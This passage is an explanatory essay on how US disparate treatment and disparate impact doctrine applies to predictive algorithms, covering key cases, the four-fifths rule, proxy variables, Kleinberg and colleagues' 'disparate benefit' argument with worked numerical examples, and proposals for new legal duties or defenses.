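# Disparate treatment, disparate impact and disparate benefit: how algorithms fit the categories of antidiscrimination law

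## Unequal treatment, unequal effects and how a predictive algorithm is built

United States antidiscrimination law, which comes from the Constitution, statutes and court decisions, prohibits governments, employers, lenders, landlords and schools from disadvantaging people because of certain traits. These protected traits include race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and under some statutes age and disability. The law has two main categories of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating a person differently because of a protected trait, whatever the motive. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification.

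Courts developed the doctrines of disparate treatment and disparate impact for human decision-makers, such as the foreman who will not promote Black workers or the personnel office that gives everyone the same needless test. Many employers, banks, colleges and criminal courts now rely on predictive algorithms, which estimate from past cases how a new applicant, borrower or defendant will turn out. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) pointed out that better prediction can bring "disparate benefits", gains that go disproportionately to disadvantaged groups. Neither doctrine has an obvious place for such gains, or for the use of a protected trait to produce them. Whether the law can accommodate them depends on the details of the two doctrines and on how people build a model.

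### Disparate treatment

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment, makes it unlawful to refuse to hire, to fire or otherwise to discriminate against any individual "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". A case is easy to decide when the employer classifies people openly, as in a notice that no women may apply, because the judge doesn't have to infer the employer's motive.

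Most cases are harder, because people who discriminate rarely announce it and some do not know they do it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than African-American-sounding ones. This is strong evidence that some of these employers discriminated, but it does not show whether any particular applicant was rejected because of race.

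Courts therefore let plaintiffs prove disparate treatment by inference. One standard way to do this comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, worked for the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas from 1956 until it laid him off in August 1964. He protested that the company's hiring was racist and joined a "stall-in", in which activists blocked the plant's access roads with their cars at the morning shift change. When the company advertised for mechanics in July 1965, Green applied. The company rejected him, citing the protests.

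The Court set an order of proof. The plaintiff must first show that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for an open job, that the employer rejected him, and that the employer then kept looking for people with his qualifications. This rules out ordinary explanations, such as the lack of a vacancy. The employer must then offer a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason. If it does, the plaintiff can try to show that the reason is a pretext. The Court accepted the stall-in as an adequate reason but sent the case back so that Green could challenge it. It suggested that the most helpful evidence would be that white employees who had done something comparably serious had kept their jobs. The procedure is meant to answer a counterfactual question, whether the company would have rehired a white mechanic with the same record.

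Disparate treatment does not require hostility. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an employer who prefers working with men, one whose staff prefer it, and one whose customers do. All three break the law if they act on the preference. An employer with no preference also breaks the law if he finds, correctly, that women leave the workforce more often than men and marks women down for it. Economists call this statistical discrimination. The average may be accurate and the policy profitable, but the policy is still unlawful because Title VII protects individuals, and it penalizes women who would have stayed.

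For algorithms this is probably the most important rule in the doctrine, because a predictive model only generalizes statistically. If sex improves the forecast, an ordinary training procedure with data on sex will put weight on it, and the employer cannot defend the result just by showing that the forecast got better. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that an unbiased employer who must ignore a true average is giving up some profit for a social goal, so the line between antidiscrimination and affirmative action is blurrier than people tend to think. Nobody could measure this sacrifice with human managers, but an analyst can measure it with a model by training one version with the trait and one without, and comparing them.

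### Disparate impact

Disparate impact doctrine began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power's Dan River Steam Station in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company kept Black workers in the Labor Department, where even the best-paid worker earned less than anyone in the four operating departments, which were all white. Since 1955 it had also required a high school diploma for new employees in every department except Labor. When it stopped confining Black workers to Labor, it extended the diploma rule to transfers out of that department. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. A few months later it began letting existing workers without a diploma transfer if they passed a general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension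 test. The passing scores were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

These rules applied to everyone. The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind them, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for workers who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, without dissent. The Court's figures on the rules' effects came from outside the plant. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a battery that included the same two tests. In the company's defense, a vice president testified that the requirements would generally improve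 the workforce, but nobody had studied whether they predicted performance. White employees who had never met the requirements were doing their jobs well and being promoted.

The Court held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer whose practice excludes Black applicants must show business necessity, meaning a real relationship to the job, and good intentions do not excuse a test that lacks one. In the same opinion, however, the Court wrote that Congress did not require anyone to hire a person for belonging to a minority, and had outlawed "discriminatory preference for any group, minority or majority". That sentence bears directly on the dispute over whether an employer may use race to help a group, which a 2026 federal reading of Title VII has intensified.

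Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A case now has three steps. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that would serve the employer's aims with a smaller disparity.

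Suppose a warehouse gives applicants a written test, and 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants pass. The usual yardstick is the ratio of the two selection rates:

$$\frac{0.42}{0.60} = 0.70$$

Under the EEOC's four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, so this test falls short. Black applicants would need a pass rate of at least 48% to meet the threshold. The rule uses the ratio of the pass rates, not the gap in percentage points. Pass rates of 90% and 72% are also 18 points apart, but their ratio is 0.80, which meets the threshold.

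Sample size also matters. With 100 applicants in each group, the gap between 60% and 42% is about 2.5 standard errors, which chance would seldom produce. With 50 in each group, it is about 1.8, and a statistician would hesitate to rule out chance. In very large pools, even small differences can be statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants in each group, pass rates of 60% and 58.8% differ by more than five standard errors, though the ratio is 0.98 and hardly anyone would call that a serious disparity. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes the four-fifths figure as a guideline that does not bind courts, and notes that the EEOC has always looked at statistical significance alongside it.

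A ratio of 0.70 only gets the warehouse's applicants through the first step. If the employer proves that test scores track later performance, the applicants would need to identify an alternative, perhaps a work-sample exercise that predicts performance equally well and passes 58% of white and 50% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.86. This is hard for outsiders to do because the employer has the records. That difficulty is one of several reasons so few discrimination plaintiffs succeed. The same chapter quotes the legal scholar Katie Eyer's figure that, of every 100 plaintiffs who litigate any kind of discrimination claim to a conclusion, 4 obtain any relief.

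### Which laws reach effects

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not contain a disparate impact rule. Two Black applicants rejected by the District of Columbia police had challenged Test 21, a civil service examination of verbal ability that required a score of at least 40 out of 80. Black applicants failed it at about four times the white rate. The two relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because Title VII did not yet cover federal employees when they sued. The court of appeals applied the *Griggs* standard, but the Supreme Court reversed. An official act violates equal protection only if it has a discriminatory purpose. An unequal effect can be evidence of that purpose, sometimes nearly conclusive evidence, but is not a violation by itself. The justices worried that a contrary rule would call into question the many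 tax, welfare and licensing laws that weigh more heavily on the poor and so on the average Black citizen. They thought any extension of the disparate impact rule should come from legislatures.

Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court defined "purpose" narrowly. Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference that ranked all those who passed a civil service examination above every nonveteran. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, a state employee, got the third-highest score on a 1973 examination but was ranked behind twelve male veterans, eleven of whom had scored lower. The Court upheld the law even though legislators could plainly foresee its effect on women, because a discriminatory purpose means choosing a course at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," its adverse effects on a group.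 A public agency that adopts a model knowing, but regretting, that it will reject more women therefore probably does not violate the Constitution.

Statutes can go further, though they differ in how far. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers unequal effects. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* quotes the Court's caveat that the Act "is not an instrument to force housing authorities to reorder their priorities". Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers anyone who receives federal money, is weaker. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's English-only driving examination, the Court treated Title VI as banning only intentional discrimination. Federal agencies had issued regulations under Title VI that covered unequal effects, but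 the Court held that private plaintiffs could not sue to enforce them.

| Law | Who must comply | Does it reach effects without intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal protection (Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments) | Governments | No. *Davis* and *Feeney* require a discriminatory purpose. |
| Title VII (1964) | Employers, unions, employment agencies | Yes, through *Griggs* and then the 1991 Act. |
| Title VI (1964) | Recipients of federal money | Not the statute itself. Agency regulations have done so, without private suits since *Sandoval*. |
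| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Sellers, landlords, advertisers and lenders in housing | Yes, through *Inclusive Communities*. |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Lenders | The text is silent. Regulators have supplied an effects test. |
| Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) | Employers, public services, public accommodations | Yes, in the text of the statute. |

What regulators supply they can also withdraw, so protection against unequal effects is least secure under Title VI and in consumer credit.

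### Two principles behind the rules

Kleinberg and colleagues describe two defenses of disparate impact doctrine, under which a neutral practice can count as discrimination. The first is that the doctrine helps detect hidden motives. If an employer cannot explain why it uses a test that keeps women out, a court may suspect that it meant to exclude them. Duke Power's decision to introduce its tests on the day Title VII took effect fits this account well. The second defense does not depend on motive. It holds that a practice that harms a traditionally subordinated group needs a strong justification, because the aim is to stop something like a caste system from perpetuating itself. *Griggs* fits this account too, since the Court accepted that the company had no discriminatory intent and traced the gap in test scores to segregated schools.

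Legal scholars distinguish two broader principles. Anticlassification is the principle that the law should stop decisions that sort people by protected traits, and antisubordination is the principle that it should stop practices that keep disadvantaged groups down. Confining Black workers to the Labor Department violates both, and when most discrimination took this form, judges had little need to choose between them.

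Predictive models more often force a choice between anticlassification and antisubordination. If a lender's model uses race and, as a result, approves more creditworthy Black borrowers than before, someone committed to anticlassification objects to the use of race even if the result is good. Someone committed to antisubordination cares mainly about the result and may well approve. If the model instead contains no protected trait but relies on postal codes and rejects most applicants from a Black neighborhood, the antisubordination supporter objects and the anticlassification supporter may well approve. Neither principle commits anyone to what Kleinberg and colleagues call fair representation, the selection of groups at socially desirable rates, which some people want but the law does not require.

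### Building a screening model

Following one model from start to finish shows where a protected trait can come in. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two programs that people usually treat as one. The screener takes one applicant's characteristics and returns a prediction. The trainer uses records of past cases to produce the screener. People make nearly all of their choices in building the trainer, and what the screener does follows more or less mechanically from those choices.

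A city that wants a model to rank applicants for its police force must first choose an outcome to predict, because a computer can't directly calculate who is a "good officer". If the city chooses the number of arrests, it will hire people who make arrests, whereas a measure of rapport with residents will lead it to hire different people. A protected trait can already matter at this stage, because the designers may compare how groups fare under each possible outcome and let that influence their choice, in either direction. The riskiest outcomes are human judgments. A model that predicts whom past managers would have hired, or how supervisors rated people, reproduces their biases even if no file mentions race.

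The next choice is the inputs, the facts about each applicant that the trainer may use. If race or sex is one of them, the model is trait-aware in the plainest sense. Subtler choices also affect the results. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an employer that records where applicants went to high school but not how they did there. Black students on average attend worse-resourced schools, and the model cannot identify those who excelled at them. Another employer might collect rankings for four-year colleges, which white students attend at higher rates, but not for two-year colleges.

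The training data are past cases, and the city knows how people performed only if it hired them. No one can fill that gap afterwards. A department that never hired women has no record of how women perform there. One that hired women and then harassed them has records of women doing badly, and a model trained on those records will predict that other women will do badly too, without showing that the workplace was the cause. An employer could even rig the data by deliberately hiring its weakest minority applicants for a while. Designers can also use the trait to repair the data, for example by collecting more cases from a group with few records or giving those cases extra weight.

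Then the trainer runs. It looks for the combination of inputs that best matches the outcome in the past cases. If left-handed officers performed like everyone else, handedness drops out. If officers with degrees did better, the degree gets weight. People often imagine a programmer choosing these weights by hand, but this is the stage at which human judgment does the least. It does, however, offer a less visible way to use a protected trait. Ordinary training minimizes prediction error. A designer can add a penalty for the gap between groups:

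$$\text{minimize} \quad \text{error} + \lambda \times |\text{selection rate}_A - \text{selection rate}_B|$$

With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. As λ grows, the trainer gives up some accuracy to narrow the gap. Computing the penalty requires each past officer's group, but the finished screener can omit the trait from its inputs, so that two new applicants who differ only in race get the same score. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* draws a rough parallel with the law, where disparate treatment applies mainly to individual decisions that rest on a trait and less to overall policies that take groups' interests into account. The chapter also warns that the technical distinction does not settle the legal question.

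Before using the screener, the designers test it on past cases they held back from training, since a model can fit the records it was trained on and still fail on new ones. The model then scores new people, a stage called prediction time. If race is an input at this stage, two otherwise identical applicants can get different scores because of their race. Of all the uses of a trait in model building, this one looks most like the open classification that disparate treatment law was written to stop.

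To turn scores into decisions, someone has to set a cutoff, such as the top 200 applicants or everyone above 70. The city could apply one cutoff to everyone. It could also use a group-specific cutoff, with a different passing score or a separate ranked list for each group. The trait then determines the outcome for some applicants, even if the model never included it.

The audit is the last point at which a protected trait can enter the process. Calculating that 60% of one group passed and 42% of another requires knowing, or estimating, who belongs to which group. A city that refuses to hold any information on race cannot tell whether its model has a disparate impact or whether an alternative would be less discriminatory. An audit does not change anyone's score, but it still deliberately uses a protected trait, and disparate impact law more or less presupposes that use.

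### Why deleting the trait is not enough

A trait-blind model, which never receives the protected trait, is a weaker safeguard than people expect because its other inputs contain much of the same information. A small invented example shows how.

Suppose an employer has equal numbers of past workers from groups A and B, and supervisors rated 60% of A and 40% of B as good. Residential segregation is strong: 80% of A live in the north of the city, and 80% of B live in the south. Within each group, northerners and southerners have the same ratings, so address has no bearing on the work. The employer deletes group membership and trains a model on address alone. The share of workers with good ratings is then:

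- in the north, 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%
- in the south, 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%

The trainer will find that address predicts ratings in these records. If the employer accepts everyone with a predicted chance above 50%, all northerners pass and all southerners fail, so 80% of group A and 20% of group B are accepted, a ratio of 0.25. The trait-blind model has turned a 20-point difference in ratings into a 60-point difference in selection. Deleting the trait did reduce the gap here, since a model given the trait would have passed all of A and none of B. But the address acts as a proxy, an input that stands in for the missing trait. If the supervisors' ratings were biased, the proxy carries that bias to new applicants.

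Real models have hundreds of inputs, and together these can make it easy to infer a person's group even when no single input reveals it. According to *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, withholding race or sex from a model typically makes a negligible difference when the data are rich.

The two doctrines handle the proxy differently. The counterfactual behind *McDonnell Douglas* is much easier to test on a model than on a manager, because one can change the applicant's race, leave everything else alone and see whether the score changes. If the model is trait-blind, the score never changes. A plaintiff claiming disparate treatment would therefore have to show that someone chose the address variable because of whom it would exclude, which is the *Feeney* question and just as hard to prove. A plaintiff claiming disparate impact can start from the ratio of 0.25, and the employer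 then has to explain what living in the north has to do with the job.

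## The case for counting disparate benefit

A model can carry old bias over to new people without receiving a protected trait, as the address example showed, but it can also undo bias. Kleinberg and colleagues built an argument on that possibility, and disparate benefit is only one part of it. They presented the argument in a working paper in February 2019, which the *Journal of Legal Analysis* published later that year.

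Kleinberg and colleagues compare a model with the human decision-maker it replaces. A flawed model may still improve on a hiring manager who looks at each résumé for six seconds on average and can't say afterwards what mattered. Human errors also fall unevenly, because some come from prejudice and others do the most damage to people with little money to absorb them. The legal rules against using race or sex developed when nobody could inspect a decision-maker's reasoning, whereas an inspector can examine a model's data, target and outputs. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore think that if the law properly regulates the people who build models, it might be more permissive about how a model uses a protected trait.

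This case contains two claims that readers often merge. The first, disparate benefit proper, is that better prediction helps the groups most often subject to errors or blanket rules, even if the model doesn't use a protected trait. The second is that a model with access to the trait can correct for biased inputs. Kleinberg and colleagues call the first claim less controversial, and they suspect that the largest gains may come from better prediction itself.

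### Better prediction without the trait

Landlords find it hard to predict which tenants will stop paying, so some protect themselves with a blanket rule, such as requiring the first and last month's rent in advance. Affluent renters can easily afford this, but a family without savings may have to move in with another household or become homeless. If landlords could predict missed payments better, they could stop requiring this of most tenants.

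The same argument applies to car loans. Low-income minority families in the United States tend to live farther from jobs, good schools and health care, and public transportation is slow, so a car matters a great deal to them. Interest rates are high partly because many borrowers don't repay their loans. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 2017 count of 6 million people at least 90 days behind on their payments. A lender that could identify the borrowers likely to repay could charge them less.

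A model that never uses race can help one race more. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants want apartments, and the landlord requires an extra month's rent from everyone. If 40 of the Black applicants and 10 of the white applicants cannot raise it, 60 Black and 90 white applicants can move in. The landlord then adopts a trait-blind model and waives the extra month for anyone the model scores as a safe payer, which is 70% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. If the same percentages hold among those who could not raise the extra rent, 28 more Black applicants and 9 more white applicants get in, for totals of 88 and 99. The ratio of the Black move-in rate to the white rate rises from 0.67 to 0.89.

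The assumption about savings is generous, since a model would probably score people without savings as riskier. But even if it cleared only 30% of them in each group, 12 more Black and 3 more white applicants would be accepted. Black applicants gain more because the old rule excluded more of them. This gain depends on the landlord using the model to waive the extra month, and not to turn away people who could have paid it.

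Kleinberg and colleagues admit that their housing and lending examples are somewhat conjectural. Their main evidence is a simulation of bail decisions in New York City, in which Black and Hispanic defendants gained most. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, access to an algorithm reduced harm more for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children than for other children, going by the point estimates. Civil rights advocates accept the general idea too. In *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which defends disparate impact law, grants that lenders might expand access to credit by using cash-flow data.

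But greater accuracy can also hurt the worse-off group. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) argue in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that the barriers of the civil rights era produced errors and disparities together, so removing a barrier often reduced both. They expect the goals of reducing errors and reducing disparities to conflict as models improve, because a model that picks up real inequalities can produce results that are more accurate but also more unequal.

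In the car loan example, suppose a lender who can't tell borrowers apart charges everyone 12%. With a better model, the lender charges safe borrowers 8% and risky ones 18%. If groups A and B are the same size, and 80% of A and 40% of B are safe, the lender's average rate stays at 12%, but group A now pays 10% on average and group B pays 14%. Safe borrowers in group B save four percentage points, even though the group as a whole pays more. Whether better prediction brings a disparate benefit therefore depends on the market and on how people use the predictions, so someone has to measure it in each case.

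### Giving the model the trait

The second claim concerns data that people have already distorted. A firm wants to assign its most lucrative clients to the salespeople who will sell the most, and it has managers' ratings to help it choose. The managers judge men sensibly but give every woman the lowest rating, which is itself disparate treatment. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this case without figures, so the numbers here are invented. This version also omits the past sales records that the firm has in their example.

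The firm employs 100 men and 100 women. Of the men, 50 have high ratings and sell 120 units a year on average, and 50 have low ratings and sell 80. The women all have low ratings and sell 100 on average, the same as the men taken together. A trait-blind model can't distinguish a woman from a low-rated man, so it makes one prediction for everyone with a low rating:

$$\frac{50 \times 80 + 100 \times 100}{150} \approx 93.3$$

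The prediction of 93.3 is 6.7 too low for the women and 13.3 too high for the low-rated men. The average prediction is 106.7 for men and 93.3 for women, although their average sales are equal.

Now suppose the model has sex as an input, both in training and at prediction time. The model can learn that ratings predict sales for men but not for women. It predicts 120 for the high-rated men, 80 for the low-rated men and 100 for the women, and the gap between the sexes disappears. Ordinary training aimed only at accuracy produced this correction, without an added bonus for women or a penalty for unequal results.

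The firm also does better. Suppose it has good clients for 100 people, picks those with the highest predictions and breaks ties by lot:

| Model | Women among the 100 chosen | Expected sales of the 100 chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Trait-blind, with ratings | 33 | 10,667 |
| Trait-blind, without ratings | 50 | 10,000 |
| Trait-aware, with ratings | 50 | 11,000 |

The middle row shows the result of dropping the biased ratings, the obvious alternative to a trait-aware model. Women are treated as well as under the trait-aware model, but the firm loses the information the ratings give about men. In other settings, there may be no unbiased input to use instead. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of mortgage lenders, who could hardly judge risk without a borrower's income, assets or repayment history. The trait-aware model also makes some men worse off, since about 17 low-rated men who would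 have got good clients under the trait-blind model get none.

Kleinberg and colleagues give a similar example from policing. Suppose Black and white residents of a city commit crimes at the same rate and the police arrest every offender, but half of all arrests of Black residents are false. Black residents then have twice as many arrests on their records as white residents. A trait-blind model that uses past arrests to predict who will miss a court date will generally predict a higher risk for Black defendants. With race as an input, the model can give each arrest of a Black defendant less weight, which makes the predicted risks equal.

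They concede that another of their examples is more controversial, because nobody in it has falsified anything. Two college applicants both score 1,100 on the SAT. One comes from New Trier, an area north of Chicago with a median family income of $145,000. The other comes from Englewood, on the city's South Side, where the median is under $20,000. The Englewood student almost certainly needed more effort and self-teaching to reach that score, so the same score may predict different college performance for the two students.

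A college could capture much of this difference with income and neighborhood crime, and many people would prefer that to using race. Kleinberg and colleagues answer that race is sometimes a predictor in its own right. In their simulation of college admissions, a race-aware model admitted more Black students at the same level of academic performance. Colleges could still consider race to promote diversity in 2019, but in 2023 the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at public and private universities, as Banks and colleagues recount.

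Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that access to a protected trait does not always help the disadvantaged group. In the sales example, the result depends on how women's recorded sales compare with those of the low-rated men. Suppose the managers had also kept women away from good clients, so that the women sold only 70 on average. The trait-aware model would then predict 70 for them, while the trait-blind model would predict 73.3. The correction worked in the original case because the managers had distorted an input but not the outcome. If they distort both, a model with access to sex can reproduce the distortion more precisely. The model also needs records of enough women to learn that their ratings are worthless.

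Biased decisions can leave records that favor the group they hurt. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes judges who release a Black defendant only if the risk appears lower than they would accept from a white one. The Black defendants they release are then safer than the white ones, and a model trained on what released defendants did will learn that difference. So "bias in, bias out" is too simple, though this mechanism requires that the outcome, here whether people came to court, is recorded fairly.

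Pauline Kim (2022) notes in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that discarding data on race or sex can sometimes make a model's bias worse, as it did for the saleswomen.

### Where a gap in scores comes from

When one group scores lower than another, a court or regulator needs to know how much of the gap the designers created and how much was there before they started. In an appendix, Kleinberg and colleagues split the gap into four parts. Write Δ for the average of some quantity in the advantaged group minus its average in the disadvantaged group. Let *f* be people's true productivity, *g* the outcome the designers chose to predict, and *r* the limited description of each person that the model receives. Let *h* be the rule the designers are trying to find, which predicts *g* from *r*, and *t* the rule that the trainer actually estimates from past cases. Then:

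$$\Delta(t \circ r) = \Delta(f) + [\Delta(g) - \Delta(f)] + [\Delta(h \circ r) - \Delta(g)] + [\Delta(t \circ r) - \Delta(h \circ r)]$$

The left side is the gap in the scores people receive. On the right, everything but that gap cancels, so the equation is true by construction, and its value lies in what the parts mean. Suppose a data-entry firm's model scores men 20 points higher than women on average:

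- **Structural disadvantage (5 points).** Men would really enter somewhat more data, perhaps because they had better training earlier in life. Discrimination elsewhere may well have caused this difference, but the model's designers did not.
- **Choice of outcome (6 points).** The firm told the trainer to predict hours at the computer. Women do more child care and so work fewer hours, and the gap in hours is equivalent to 11 points.
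- **Choice of inputs (7 points).** The model receives only part of what matters about each applicant, and the missing facts would have favored women. Even the ideal rule for these inputs would produce a gap of 18 points.
- **Training (2 points).** The firm has few records of women, or unrepresentative ones, and the estimated rule is worse for women than the ideal rule would be.

In the sales example, the first, second and fourth parts are zero because men and women sell the same amount, the firm predicts actual sales, and the records are ample. The whole gap of 13.3 comes from the choice of inputs, and adding sex as an input removes it.

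The choice of outcome can matter a great deal. Rambachan and colleagues discuss an algorithm that affected the care of millions of American patients. It was meant to enroll the sickest patients in programs that coordinate their care, but it predicted the cost of their care instead of how sick they were, which produced large racial disparities in enrollment. Rambachan and colleagues use a simpler framework that divides disparities into differences in base rates, in measurement error and in estimation error. Better data and a better outcome measure can reduce the last two. Differences in base rates reflect social conditions, and changing them may require policies that begin long before an algorithm assesses anyone.

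The four-part equation has limits as evidence. Nobody observes true productivity, so an expert can show what happens if the firm changes its outcome measure but cannot prove how much of the remaining gap is structural. The equation also describes average scores, and a cutoff can turn a small gap in scores into a large gap in selection. Finally, the equation applies better to the second claim than to the first. Giving a model the protected trait can shrink the part of the gap that comes from inputs, but the landlord's tenants gained because the landlord relaxed a rule, and would have done so even if the racial gap in predicted risk had stayed the same.

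### Records open to inspection

Kleinberg and colleagues are optimistic only if firms record the outcome they chose, the inputs they made available, the training data and the training procedure, and let others examine these records and experiment with the model. They warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect.

They illustrate the difference with a real estate company that has hired few women. If managers chose the staff, the company can say that it values work experience more than education, and nobody can establish whether that was the real reason. If the company used a model and kept the records, the plaintiff's experts can change an applicant's sex and see whether the score changes. Even if it doesn't, they can still find that the model predicts first-year sales, that this target disadvantages women, and that predicting sales over two years would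 not. If switching targets would barely change total sales, the company will struggle to defend its choice.

Inspectors could also train their own model on the same data. If it predicts much better than the firm's, the firm may have built a poor model on purpose. They could feed the trainer simulated records in which Black applicants are the more productive group and check whether the resulting model still favors white applicants. They could also compare the outcome the firm says it values with years of its own performance reviews. A claim to value punctuality above all would be suspicious if the firm had never rewarded punctuality before.

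All this costs money. Some systems, such as web search and online advertising, retrain so often that their operators may not store enough to reconstruct what the system was doing on a given day. Kleinberg and colleagues note that Congress accepted heavy record-keeping costs after the 2008 financial crisis, when it required firms to keep records of every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. Public agencies have a different problem because they often buy models from private vendors, who don't want to reveal how their products work.

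Rambachan and colleagues summarize a theoretical model in which a regulator who cares about equity faces firms that may not, some of which may want to discriminate. The regulator can ban inputs. If firms must disclose all their training data and their training procedure, the best policy is to let them use any characteristic that predicts the outcome, including protected traits. Much of the argument for permission therefore depends on disclosure. The regulator in the model judges policies by their outcomes, so the result will not persuade anyone who thinks that sorting people by race is wrong in itself.

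In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) also argue that algorithms make disparities easier to expose, but they do not want new legal rules. They think existing disparate impact law is adequate and that plaintiffs mainly lack information.

### What a legal category would have to do

Kleinberg and colleagues named the effect disparate benefit, and they argue that applying current antidiscrimination rules mechanically to algorithms might harm the people those rules protect. They expect courts to be very uncomfortable with models that consider race, and they write that this discomfort "might well be a mistake". But they decline to give a final view on what current law forbids, and they do not draft a third cause of action or a new defense. Nobody else appears to have drafted either one under the name of disparate benefit, though several writers have proposed or discussed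 something close to one of the forms it could take.

One form would be a duty that makes a landlord who kept the blanket deposit rule when a proven model was available liable to the families the rule shut out. *Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) comes nearest to this. It proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people. Lobel observes that lawmakers have written many rules requiring a human in the loop and almost none requiring automation. Her candidates for a mandate include software that detects pay gaps and systems that automatically clear eligible people's old criminal records. The proposal covers self-driving trucks as well as civil rights, and it isn't specific to disadvantaged groups.

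Such a general duty would be hard to administer, because a court would first have to decide what counts as outperforming. A model can predict hours worked better than managers do and still be bad at identifying productive employees. A narrower duty fits existing law more easily. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Kim and colleagues (2024) would require a company whose model has a disparate impact to show that it made a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before using the model. They also want new regulations to require such searches while a model is being built. This duty is meant to reduce a harm, and nobody could sue under it merely because a company had not adopted a model.

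The second form would be a defense, which only the claim about protected traits needs, since a trait-blind model does not openly classify anyone. A low-rated man who lost his clients because of the trait-aware model would sue for disparate treatment, and the firm would answer that it used sex to correct a rating biased against women. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) opens with a similar question about an employer that uses race in a promotion model to counteract the disparate impact a race-blind model would have. The article warns that courts will soon face such questions without clear answers, but concludes that antidiscrimination law leaves room for race-aware affirmative action in the design of algorithms.

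Such an employer would still be taking a risk. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, argue that courts will probably treat many techniques for making algorithms fairer as "algorithmic affirmative action", which carries serious risks under equal protection. Banks and colleagues think the Supreme Court's recent reasoning could extend even to an employer that retrains a model on reweighted data to narrow a racial gap. Congress could write a defense into Title VII, but that would not exempt public employers from the Constitution. Congress would also have to specify what an employer must prove, probably at least that the input was biased, that the outcome was not, and that using the trait made predictions more accurate.

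Under the third and most modest form, a court would weigh disparate benefit when deciding whether a disparity is justified. This could matter for the landlord's model, which waived the extra month's rent for 70% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. That ratio of 0.78 is just under the four-fifths threshold used in employment. The waivers alone would be a warning sign of disparate impact, although the model let in 28 more Black tenants than the rule it replaced.

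Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, proposes judging a criminal justice algorithm by its long-term effects on racial stratification and by the net burden it places on a racial minority, meaning the burden after benefits are subtracted. Huq wrote about coercion by the state, however, so an employer or landlord would have to persuade a court to apply the same test to hiring or housing.

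Banks and colleagues point out that a model can have several disparities at once, in selection rates, error rates and what a given score means for each group, and that reducing one often increases another. Someone then has to weigh the harms and benefits of each, and disparate impact law gives little guidance on how. Kleinberg and colleagues raise the same difficulty with a choice between two hiring models, one of which yields workers who are 1% more productive but hires 10% fewer minority applicants. The records can establish those percentages, but not whether the extra output justifies hiring fewer minority applicants.

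A court that counted benefits would also need a baseline. The landlord's model is clearly better for Black applicants than the old deposit rule, but it is worse for them than another model that predicts missed payments equally well and waives the extra month for 80% of them. The search for a less discriminatory alternative depends on comparing the two models. A landlord who could win by showing an improvement over the old rule would have little reason to look for the better model.

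## The view that the law of unequal effects already fits algorithms

Disparate impact law already calls for courts to compare one model with another when they look for a less discriminatory alternative. Some legal scholars therefore think the law needs no third category. They think existing doctrine can handle algorithms, and may handle them better than it ever handled human decisions, provided plaintiffs can get the evidence. They are responding to critics who thought the doctrine would permit most predictive models.

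### How a good prediction could excuse a bad practice

An employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by proving business necessity. Case law and the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines accept proof that the practice predicts job performance. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, pointed out that data mining is designed to find such predictive correlations. Unless there is a practical way to show that a correlation is spurious, they wrote, Title VII "would appear to bless its use", even if the correlation reflects past prejudice or flawed data.

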